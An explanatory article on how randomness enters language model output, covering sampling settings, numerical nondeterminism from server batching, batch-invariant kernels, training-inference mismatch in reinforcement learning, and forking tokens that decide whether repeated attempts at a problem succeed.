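# Randomness in language model sampling and repeated attempts at the same problem

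## How does a language model choose its words, and where does chance enter?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When someone sends it a question, it builds the answer one small piece at a time, using a random draw to choose each piece from several plausible continuations. The same question sent twice to the same model therefore often gets two different answers. The answers may differ only in wording, or one may be right and the other wrong.

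Engineers deliberately built in the random draw, a small operation that a model performs thousands of times per answer. Because of it, someone whose first request fails can send the same request again and may get a correct solution on the second try or the tenth. Researchers call this repeated sampling. It raises the practical questions of how many tries are worth paying for and how to recognise the correct one. The randomness also makes test scores harder to interpret, because they shift a little each time someone reruns the test.

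### One step of generation

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the unfinished sentence "For breakfast she had a bowl of", a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Tokens that fit better as the next piece of text, based on patterns in the model's training data, get higher scores.

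A score can be any number, including a negative one, so a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the total, which makes them add up to 1. Suppose only three tokens matter: "cereal" with a score of 2, "porridge" with 1 and "soup" with 0. The powers of *e* are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. "Cereal" therefore gets 67 percent of the probability, "porridge" 24 percent and "soup" 9 percent.

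Chance enters when the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.67 selects "cereal", a number between 0.67 and 0.91 selects "porridge", and anything higher selects "soup". This weighted draw is called sampling. If the number is 0.80, the software appends "porridge" to the sentence and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes new scores for what comes next. The process repeats until the draw selects a special token that marks the end of the answer.

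In principle, the network always computes the same scores from the same text. Chance enters in a separate step outside the network, which uses those scores to draw a token at random. In standard text generation, the model cannot go back and delete a drawn token such as "porridge"; it can only add later words that correct it.

### Temperature

Users and engineers can change the odds of the draw without touching the model. The main control is the temperature, written *T*, which divides every score before softmax does its work. For a token *i* with score *s*, the probability becomes

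pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where exp(x) means *e* to the power *x* and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores as they are. For the breakfast sentence, the formula gives these odds:

| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cereal | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| porridge | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| soup | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

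Lowering the temperature increases the likelier tokens' lead over the others and raising it shrinks that lead, but the ranking stays the same. For example, "cereal" is 7.4 times as likely as "porridge" at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times at 1, and 1.6 times at 2.

The same temperature can produce a lot of variation in one model and hardly any in another. For *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) put each question of a four-option general-knowledge test to a model ten times. In most runs they let the model write only three tokens, enough for the letter of its choice, so almost all the variation came from a single draw. Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small open model from Meta, gave the same letter at least nine times out of ten on 79 percent of the questions at temperature 0.3, 62 percent at 0.7 and 50 percent at 1.0. For llama-3.3-70b, which has about nine times as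 many parameters, the figures were 98, 96 and 94 percent. Presumably the larger model puts nearly all the probability on one letter for most questions, so raising the temperature seldom changes its answer.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens, and switching the draw off

A vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens has a long tail of very unlikely ones, whose probabilities add up. If tokens that make no sense in context have a combined probability of 1 percent at each step, an answer of 1,000 tokens will contain about ten of them. Two common settings remove the tail before each token is drawn.

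Top-k keeps only the *k* highest-scoring tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With *k* = 2 at temperature 1, "soup" drops out of the breakfast example, and the probabilities become 73 percent for "cereal" and 27 percent for "porridge". Top-k's weakness is that *k* stays fixed while the number of sensible continuations varies, from one after "The capital of France is" to hundreds after "My sister's name is".

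Top-p adapts to this by starting from the most probable token and working down the list until the probabilities add up to *p*, then discarding the remaining tokens. In an example from Google's documentation for app developers, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5, so the model draws from A and B and excludes C. Top-p is also called nucleus sampling, as in *Request and Response*, Amazon Web Services' reference page for the Claude models it offers.

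The extreme case is greedy decoding, which keeps only the most probable token at every step. The temperature formula approaches greedy decoding as *T* shrinks towards zero, because the top token's lead grows without limit. The formula divides by *T*, so it is undefined at zero, and software that accepts a temperature of 0 skips the draw and takes the top token.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, does not always produce the most likely sentence. Suppose "cereal" has a probability of 60 percent and is followed by one of two equally likely endings, so each full sentence has a probability of 30 percent. "Porridge" has a probability of 40 percent, but one ending follows it 90 percent of the time, so that sentence has a probability of 36 percent. Greedy decoding picks "cereal" and therefore misses the more likely sentence.

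Fixing the seed is another way to make the draws repeatable, and it doesn't change the odds. A seed is the starting number for the formula that computers usually use to produce "random" numbers, and the same seed gives the same sequence. A user who fixes it should therefore get the same draws each time, even at temperature 1. Google offers a seed setting on its cloud platform as a "best effort" but does not guarantee identical output. Changing the model or the temperature can also alter the response under the same seed. If the tokens' scores change, the same random number can select a different token.

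### Thousands of draws in one answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working, often hidden from the user, before it answers. The working consists of ordinary tokens, and each one becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next.

Most leading models now work this way, and users of some models cannot opt out. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that developers cannot turn off the model's thinking, but can control its depth with an "effort" setting. The working can be very long. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens. Anthropic sets the same limit per request for Claude Fable 5.2, and the hidden working counts towards it. Typical answers are far shorter, but a hard problem can easily take thousands of tokens.

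With that many draws, two runs are unlikely to be identical even if each draw is nearly certain. If the top token has a probability of 99.9 percent at every step, a 1,000-token answer follows the top choice throughout 37 percent of the time, and a 5,000-token answer does so 0.7 percent of the time. In real text, the next token is practically fixed for long stretches, and the probability splits between real alternatives in a few places. But the probabilities still multiply across steps, so a long answer almost never comes out the same way twice.

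### Attempts, success rates and verifiers

Researchers who study this variation count attempts, where an attempt is one complete run of a model on a problem, started from scratch. Sending the same question in a new chat is a second attempt, but writing "try again" in the old chat is not, because the model then continues from text that includes its first answer.

Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot in ten separate chats for a spreadsheet formula that adds up the invoices due this month. Three of the ten formulas work, so the worker estimates that the success rate, the probability that a single attempt is correct, is about 30 percent. This rate is specific to this model with these settings on this problem, and it may be quite different for another problem. If the worker made ten attempts at each of three more tasks, the chatbot might get one task right all ten times, another once, and the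 last never.

Fourteen of the model's forty attempts at these four tasks worked, so the average success rate of a single attempt is 35 percent. Researchers call this pass@1, and it is the relevant number for a user who asks only once. On three of the four tasks, at least one of the ten attempts worked, so pass@10 is 75 percent. In general, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct, and some researchers call it coverage. A short formula gives its growth with *k*, which depends heavily on how much the success rate varies from problem to problem.

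The gap between 35 and 75 percent makes repeated attempts attractive, but pass@10 counts a success if any of the ten formulas works, and the worker still has to find one that does. One way is to run each formula on last month's invoices, for which the total is already known, and throw out every formula that gives a different figure. This check is a verifier, a term for anything that accepts or rejects an attempt. Programmers use test suites as verifiers, mathematicians use proof-checking software, and another language model can also serve as one, though less reliably. Verifiers make mistakes, such as accepting a wrong attempt, which is called a false positive. For example, a formula that ignores the due date would pass the worker's check if every invoice last month happened to be due in that month.

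Agreement between attempts is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than checking the answer. In the experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues, llama-3.3-70b at temperature 0.3 gave the same answer letter nine or ten times on nearly every question, and that letter was wrong on 18 percent of all questions. Asking again hardly helps on those questions, because the model's success rate on them is close to zero.

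### Who can still switch the draw off?

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the variation that engineers intend, which comes from the random draw, but not the unintended variation that comes from the arithmetic. The scores can shift by tiny amounts from one run to the next because servers round their numbers and add them in an order that depends on how busy the servers are. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, distinguishes between the two kinds of variation and describes the company's effort to remove the unintended kind.

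Many current reasoning models don't let users change the temperature, which was routine a few years ago. In early 2025, Anthropic let developers set any temperature from 0 to 1 and recommended values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice questions, but warned that even 0.0 would not make the results fully deterministic. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic now tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and the server rejects requests that use some values. Anthropic had already rejected any value other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

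OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, so developers can't set the temperature on those models. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but developers must turn off reasoning to adjust either sampling setting.

Google has moved more gradually. It still accepts other temperatures for Gemini 3, but its *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0. Unlike the other providers' instructions, the guide gives a reason: Google has optimised these models' reasoning for that setting, and lower values may cause loops or worse results, especially on complex mathematics. This reverses the older advice about analytical questions. The setting has no effect on two later models, according to Schmalbach's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and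 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature …*, a software developer's summary of Google's migration guide. Requests that include a temperature still go through, so a developer may not notice that it does nothing. Google plans to have future generations reject such requests. Some Chinese models restrict the setting too. The documentation for the Kimi family lists temperature as "Cannot be modified" for some of its models.

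Anyone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own hardware still has full control over the draw and can set the temperature to 0. Even at that setting, Thinking Machines points out, the popular programs for running such models do not reliably return the same answer twice.

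## Why do answers still vary when sampling is switched off?

At temperature 0, the same prompt should give the same answer every time, as long as the model computes the same scores. On a server that many people share, the scores often vary between runs. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight difference can change which one scores higher.

Anyone who uses a commercial model through its API can see this variation. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each of a set of prompts to gpt-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, 20 or 30 times at temperature 0 and got roughly one distinct answer for every four requests. According to Nicholson's summary, Atil and colleagues had earlier run leading models ten times each under supposedly deterministic settings, and the answers did not all match. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026)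 cites the most extreme figure from Atil's study, a gap of up to 70 percent in task score between the best and worst outcomes.

### Rounded sums depend on their order

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. It loses the other two 4s the same way, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair still rounds to 1,000, but the second pair makes 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The exact sum is 1,012. Both orders are valid, but they give different totals because the machine rounds after each addition.

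Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number BF16 can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers to 1 one at a time leaves 1, because each sum rounds back down, but adding them to each other first gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same result.

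A model performs billions of additions to compute the scores for a single token, many of them in sums with thousands of terms. If the order of those additions changes between two runs, the last digits of the scores change.

### Other people's requests change the order

Models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of operations in parallel. Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation for the changing order: parallel threads finish at unpredictable times, and each adds its result to a running total as soon as it is done. Horace He quotes their passage in a September 2025 essay for Thinking Machines and argues that it misses the main cause.

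Programmers call this first-come, first-added operation an atomic add, and it makes results unpredictable. But the software that runs a language model hardly ever uses it, because there are equally fast ways to add in a fixed order. He multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same result to the last bit each time. If random thread timing were the cause, some of those results should have differed.

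He's explanation starts with batching. To save money, a server processes many users' requests together, because a GPU that works on one request at a time is mostly idle. The batch grows and shrinks from one token to the next as requests arrive and finish. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, split up their sums differently depending on the batch's size.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four numbers and a chip with two processors. When the batch holds a single row, the kernel gives each processor two of the numbers to add, so that neither sits idle, and then adds the two results. When the batch holds four rows, there is enough work for both processors, and each adds up whole rows from left to right. If the row is 1,000, 4, 4, 4 and each sum is rounded to three significant digits, the same request would get 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a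 busy one.

A server gives exactly the same answers when it receives the same set of requests and handles them in the same way. But a user controls only one of those requests and cannot see the others, so the answers look random to the user. He expects the same problem on processors other than GPUs, because it comes from batching.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested this explanation on several families of open models. When the GPU type, software versions, number format and batch size were fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The content of the other requests in the batch never mattered. Cankaya did find one case of random thread order, in a kernel for models with weights compressed to integers. The common explanation is therefore correct for a few kernels, but it does not account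 for the variation that most users see.

The order of the additions can also change when a server reuses saved intermediate results for text it has already processed, or works through a long prompt in pieces. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that a server groups the additions differently if it reads 100 tokens at once and then generates 50 than if it reads all 150 at once. In Nicholson's results, Llama3.1-8b ran alone on a GPU with a batch size of 1 and still gave about one distinct answer for every eleven runs, when perfect repetition would have given one for every 20 or 30. Reuse of saved results is a plausible cause, but Nicholson did not test for it.

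### One thousand requests about Richard Feynman

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 992 must have diverged later, since no single version accounts for more than 78 answers. When the company replaced the kernels with ones that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

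That example used one prompt, and both birthplaces are correct. Xin and colleagues tested problems where a changed answer could be wrong. They gave two models 1,319 school-level mathematics problems at three levels of server load: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all of them at once. The models used greedy decoding, and only the load varied. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the load changed the wording of 790 solutions and the final answer to 33 problems. For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed 484 solutions and 16 final answers. Most changes in wording therefore left the final answer the same, but 1 to 3 percent of problems switched answers only because the server load changed. Accuracy barely changed, because about as many answers switched from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

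### Which tokens are at risk

Rounding changes the scores only slightly, so it can alter a greedy choice only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same problem on a different setup, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the software picked "have" and the two answers diverged.

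Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured changes in the probabilities rather than in the text. They ran each general-knowledge question 50 times alongside other questions, on four models and four types of chip, and compared the probabilities up to the point where the texts first diverged. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably and by similar amounts across that range. These limits are approximate, and Fu and colleagues elsewhere put them at 0.1 and 0.9.

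The softmax function explains the pattern. The raw scores wobble by similar amounts for all tokens, but if the score of a token with probability *p* shifts by a small amount *d*, its probability shifts by approximately

*p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*

A shift of 0.04 in a token's logit changes its probability by one percentage point if the probability was 50 percent, but by only 0.04 of a point if it was 99 percent. Most tokens are close to certain, so two answers can stay identical for a hundred tokens before they differ.

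The numerical variation was also about the same size in small and large models, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models give more variable answers because they have more near-ties between tokens or write longer answers, not because their arithmetic is noisier. Reasoning models should therefore be prone to varying answers, because their working is long and, as Yuan and colleagues found, their two leading tokens are often nearly tied.

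### Twelve ways to run the same model

Conditions other than load can also differ between two runs. Yuan and colleagues tested four small models, all using greedy decoding, in twelve setups each. The setups combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. One of the tests was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition.

In their abstract, Yuan and colleagues report "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which sounds like the gap between the best and worst setup. Their detailed results show that it is a standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average:

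| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

*Standard deviation of AIME 2024 accuracy across twelve setups, in percentage points. FP16 is a 16-bit format that keeps slightly more digits than BF16.*

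The gap between the best and worst setups must be much larger than 9 points. When the first model ran on four L40S cards, one of the two GPU types, changing only the batch size gave three scores with a standard deviation of 13.47 points. For three scores to vary that much, the highest and lowest must be at least 23 points apart, or seven problems out of 30. A few changed answers move the score a lot on such a small test, so these figures overstate the variation to expect on a larger one. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

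The number format made the biggest difference. In BF16, the first model's twelve answers diverged on every AIME problem, after 46 tokens on average, while in FP32 they never diverged. But FP32 takes about twice the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than FP32 and is almost as stable.

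Higher numerical precision makes a changed token less likely but still possible. In FP32, the first model's answers still diverged on 24 percent of the hardest programming problems in the study.

It remains unclear whether the probabilities vary more with large or small batches. Fu and colleagues found that they varied more as the batch grew, while Yuan and colleagues found that they varied less. The two experiments are hard to compare because Fu and colleagues repeated runs on one GPU, while Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware setups at each batch size.

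### Fixing the order of addition

As a remedy, Thinking Machines proposes batch-invariant kernels, which split up every sum in the same way whatever the size of the batch. In the example with two processors, the kernel would always add the row in pairs, even when the batch holds four rows and adding in pairs is extra work. Such kernels are slower because they cannot switch to the fastest method for each batch.

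Thinking Machines measured how much batch-invariant kernels slow generation by producing 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B on a single GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, took 26 seconds. A first version with batch-invariant kernels took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60 percent longer than the standard version.

Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely because it depends on the model, the hardware and the traffic. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed that one user who needs a repeatable answer can slow down everyone else. Their server generated 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

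Several groups have since found methods with less overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed and then recompute the recent ones in a batch of fixed size. If a token differs, the server resumes from the last one that matched. Only requests that need repeatability require this extra work. Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary kernels but process each prompt separately and then pad every batch to a constant size with dummy entries, so the kernels don't switch methods. This produced 15 to 324 percent more output than batch-invariant kernels did.

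Xin and colleagues report the smallest slowdown so far. They found that many fast kernels already add in a fixed order, and that the variation arises because the server uses different kernels for different batches. Their system fixes the few values that determine which kernel is used. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into vLLM and its rival SGLang. The highest ratios come from overloaded servers, where requests pile up. In two cases measured at loads each system could sustain, the built-in modes took a little over twice as long as Xin and colleagues' system.

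Support for batch invariance is now fairly broad but unfinished. vLLM users can turn it on with a single setting, but the feature is still in beta, according to the program's documentation page *Batch Invariance*. It works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have tested it on several dozen models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Chinese company DeepSeek used batch-invariant kernels to both train and run its V4 models, "with minimal performance overhead" according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

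These methods guarantee repeatable output only when the type of GPU, the software versions and usually the number of GPUs stay the same. Much of the variation that Yuan and colleagues measured came from changing the hardware, and batch-invariant kernels alone would not remove it.

### Why small errors can upset training

A few changed words rarely matter to someone chatting with a model, but they matter more in reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and a checker grades each one. The training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

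Developers normally use two programs to train a model on its own attempts. A fast one, such as vLLM, generates the attempts, and a second one recomputes the probability of every token in them and adjusts the model's weights. Both programs use the same weights, but they round and add differently, so they compute different probabilities. Suppose the first program draws a token with a probability of 30 percent, and the second computes 25 percent for the same token. The usual training method divides a token's current probability by its probability when it was drawn. Here that ratio starts at 0.83 instead of 1, as if training had already made the token less likely, so the adjustment is the wrong size.

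Most of these disagreements are tiny, but a few are large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) records tokens to which one program gave nearly three times the probability that the other did. It also compares two training runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B that differed only in whether the two programs used identical arithmetic. With the ordinary mismatch, the model improved at first and then got worse, with its score on AIME 2024 problems falling from 0.293 to 0.067. With identical arithmetic, training stayed stable and the score reached 0.534.

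A further experiment in the same paper suggests why. After each of the first ten training steps of a smaller model, the researchers checked whether tokens had become more or less likely in the program that generates the attempts. The probability had moved the opposite way from what was intended for 17.3 percent of tokens, but it moved as intended for every token when the arithmetic was identical.

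Training can also be stabilized without making the arithmetic identical. In Thinking Machines' experiment, training collapsed when the company ignored the mismatch, but ran smoothly when it rescaled each token's contribution to account for the difference between the two probabilities. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues that such corrections still leave the weights suited to the training program, while users get their answers from the inference program. It recommends switching from BF16 to FP16, whose extra digits reduce the mismatch itself.

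*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes during training, disputing the view that it is constant background noise. It proposes taking smaller learning steps at set intervals. This fits the other results if rounding starts the mismatch and large steps make it worse. In the two Qwen runs, removing the mismatch was enough to prevent a collapse, but other changes might also have worked.

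### Repeatable attempts can still differ

With greedy decoding on a batch-invariant server, making several attempts serves no purpose, since a second try would only reproduce the first. But users can keep the random draw and still make it repeatable by fixing the seed. The example in vLLM's documentation does this, with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42.

Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, because a change in the batch can shift the probabilities. If the boundary between "cereal" and "porridge" in the breakfast example moves from 0.670 to 0.673, a random number of 0.672 selects "porridge" in one run and "cereal" in the next. The server must also give each request its own sequence of random numbers. Zhao and colleagues attach the sequence to the request instead of to its place in the batch, because requests can change places during processing.

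With both precautions, each seed produces its own attempt, which anyone with the same setup can replay. Xin and colleagues generated 512 solutions to mathematics problems at temperature 1 with each of three models, then repeated them in different batches. For every model, all 512 matched to the last bit. SGLang's built-in mode was less reliable. Its seeded answers stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but changed when another request used greedy decoding or top-p.

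Someone who attempts a problem eleven times, using seeds 1 to 11, gets eleven different solutions. If only the seventh is correct, running seed 7 again on the same hardware and software reproduces that solution word for word.

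## How does one different word lead to a different solution?

Attempts with different seeds often start with the same words, but sooner or later a random draw produces a different token. The model computes each token's probabilities from all the text before it, so that difference affects every later draw.

A single token, even a comma, may decide whether a solution is correct. In an example from *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, starts its solution to a school mathematics problem with "There are 4 friends". The most probable next token is a comma, and the solution that follows doesn't count the birthday host. When the researchers weakened the model's preference for common tokens, "invited" became the most probable next token, and the solution counted the host and reached the right answer. The weakening also applied to the rest of the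 solution, so the word "invited" may not be the only reason the answer changed.

Suppose a solution contains one choice between two tokens, one with a probability of 70 percent and the other with 30 percent. The chance that two runs both pick the first is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both pick the second is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58 percent of the time. If the solution contains ten such choices, the chance that two runs agree on all of them is 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4 percent. Eleven runs form 55 pairs, so the chance that any two of them make the same ten choices is at most 24 percent. In real text, the runs would differ even more, because each choice changes which choices come up later.

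The choice can also change the success rate. If solutions that take the first token are correct 10 percent of the time and those that take the second are correct 60 percent of the time, a new attempt has a 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 percent chance of success, which falls to 10 percent once it draws the first token. Researchers call a token with this much influence on the rest of the text a forking token.

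### Resampling an answer token by token

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens in an answer written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. At each position in the answer, they listed the tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent, inserted each in turn, and had the model finish the answer 30 times for each token. They used a second model to extract the final answers. This showed them which final answers were still likely at each position, and they used a statistical test to find the positions where the mix changed abruptly.

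One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who has the same birthday but was born in 1967. Nearly all continuations from there gave Mia Sara as the final answer, whereas "Robin" in the same place led to a completely different mix of final answers. The model's confidence was about 40 percent at the first token and close to 100 percent at the last, so measuring only the end of the answer would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

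In a physics question, the solution depended on one digit. The model had written a formula that works out at 8.9 m/s², the correct option, but the next token was more likely to be "9" (54 percent) than "8" (29 percent). The answer continued with 9.8, the familiar value for gravity on Earth. A seemingly harmless token also affected the result in a problem about electricity consumption. The most likely final answer was $3,528 if the next token opened a parenthesis and $504 if a different token came up, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most likely one at the start.

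The share of answers with at least one abrupt change varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Answers with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| General-knowledge questions, multiple choice | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 30% |
| School mathematics, free answer | 27% |
| Short stories with two permitted endings | 7% |
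| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% |

In most of the answers without such a change, one final answer dominated throughout. The method uses about a million tokens per answer, so Bigelow and colleagues tested only 30 questions on most tasks. With so few questions, gaps of a few percentage points mean little.

This test can miss unlikely alternatives. A token with a probability of 5 percent barely changes the average at its own position, but a long answer has many positions where such a token could be drawn. Bigelow and colleagues therefore also estimated how often a model would finish an answer without drawing any token that would greatly change the mix of final answers. The estimates averaged between 13 and 33 percent, depending on the task. The average was 20 percent even for the coin flips, which had no abrupt changes.

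Someone who accidentally says that Billy woke up in a "hole" instead of a "hotel" would normally correct the slip. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a language model might instead continue with a story about a hole. They acknowledge that models with hidden reasoning may behave differently. A reasoning model can write "wait" and redo a wrong step, but whether it does so also depends on random sampling.

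### How many tokens are forks?

Resampling every token would be very expensive for a reasoning model that writes thousands of them per answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used a cheaper measure, the entropy of the probabilities at each position:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

pᵢ is the probability of token *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With two tokens, entropy is 0.008 for a 99.9/0.1 split, 0.61 for 70/30, 0.67 for 60/40 and 0.69 for 50/50.

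Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, wrote at temperature 1 while solving AIME problems. Half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so sampling would almost always pick the same token. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a 60/40 choice. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words that connect one step of reasoning to the next, such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose". Those with the lowest entropy completed words, formulas or lines of code.

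The pattern also appears in other models. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 45.9 million tokens from three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, and those with the highest entropy were again mainly transition words.

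Wang and colleagues call the most uncertain fifth of tokens "forking tokens". To test whether the name fits, they set one temperature for those tokens and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens hurt the model's AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forking tokens gave far better scores than raising it elsewhere, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense. The forking tokens therefore matter as a group, but the experiment cannot show which of them changed a solution.

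By this definition, a 5,000-token solution would contain about 1,000 forks, which is hard to believe. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, object that many uncertain tokens are just different ways of writing the same thing. Their example is a position where the model could write "company" or "company's". The entropy is high, but the choice hardly affects the rest of the solution.

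Pang and colleagues therefore use entropy only to find candidate positions. They take the five most uncertain positions in an answer, try three alternative tokens at each, and have the model generate ten completions, called rollouts, for each alternative. A position counts as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the rollouts reach a different final answer. The test resembles that of Bigelow and colleagues but covers far fewer positions.

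They applied it to a financial auditing task in which a model decides whether two figures in a company's documents refer to the same fact. Genuine forks included "2024" versus "2023" and "different" versus "consistent". In some of the models they trained, connecting words such as "but", "if" and "because" often passed the test too, so at least some of the words that Wang and colleagues found are not filler. However, if the model is about equally likely to give either answer, the completions will often disagree with the original whatever token the researchers insert, and the test may count harmless positions as forks.

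### Restarting from the middle

If a user kept the first half of a failed solution and had the model rewrite the rest, the new attempt would still contain every choice made in that half. In the actress example, restarting just after "Mia" would almost always give the same wrong answer, but if the restart came just before "Mia", the model could still produce "Robin".

Averaged over many solutions, restarts that keep the first half should do exactly as well as fresh attempts, because a first half and a second half drawn with the same settings make up an ordinary attempt. A restart is more likely than usual to succeed after a good first half and less likely after a bad one, but these differences balance out.

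*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) nevertheless reports that accuracy on general-knowledge questions dropped sharply when a small reasoning model, DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-8B, restarted its answers partway through. Accuracy fell further after a restart at the 200th token than at the 25th, and the paper concludes that the model had already committed to a line of reasoning. Commitment would explain why continuations of the same text resemble one another, but it cannot lower their average accuracy. Some other difference must have contributed, perhaps in the sampling settings or the choice of original answers. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) branched at the token where the model was least certain and found that later starting points can give better results than fresh starts.

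### Wording, method and error

Two attempts can have almost no sentences in common and still contain the same solution. For the office worker who asked for a formula to add up the invoices due this month, two formulas may list the same conditions in a different order. They differ only in wording, so if one fails, the other will too. A third formula may use a different method, first marking the relevant invoices in a separate column and then adding up the marked ones, and it may work where the others fail.

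The failed formulas can also make different mistakes or share the same one. If one ignores the year, another skips the last day of the month and another counts paid invoices, the worker can reasonably hope that the next attempt will avoid all three. If every failed formula ignores the year, the next one probably will too, even if it looks new.

Much of the variation between attempts is only in the wording. In Xin and colleagues' test of server load, most of the reworded solutions kept their final answer. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares uncertain tokens (the top 30 percent by entropy) with tokens that set the strategy of a solution. Most strategy tokens were uncertain, but fewer than 10 percent of uncertain tokens were strategy tokens. Many of the rest affected only phrasing or calculation.

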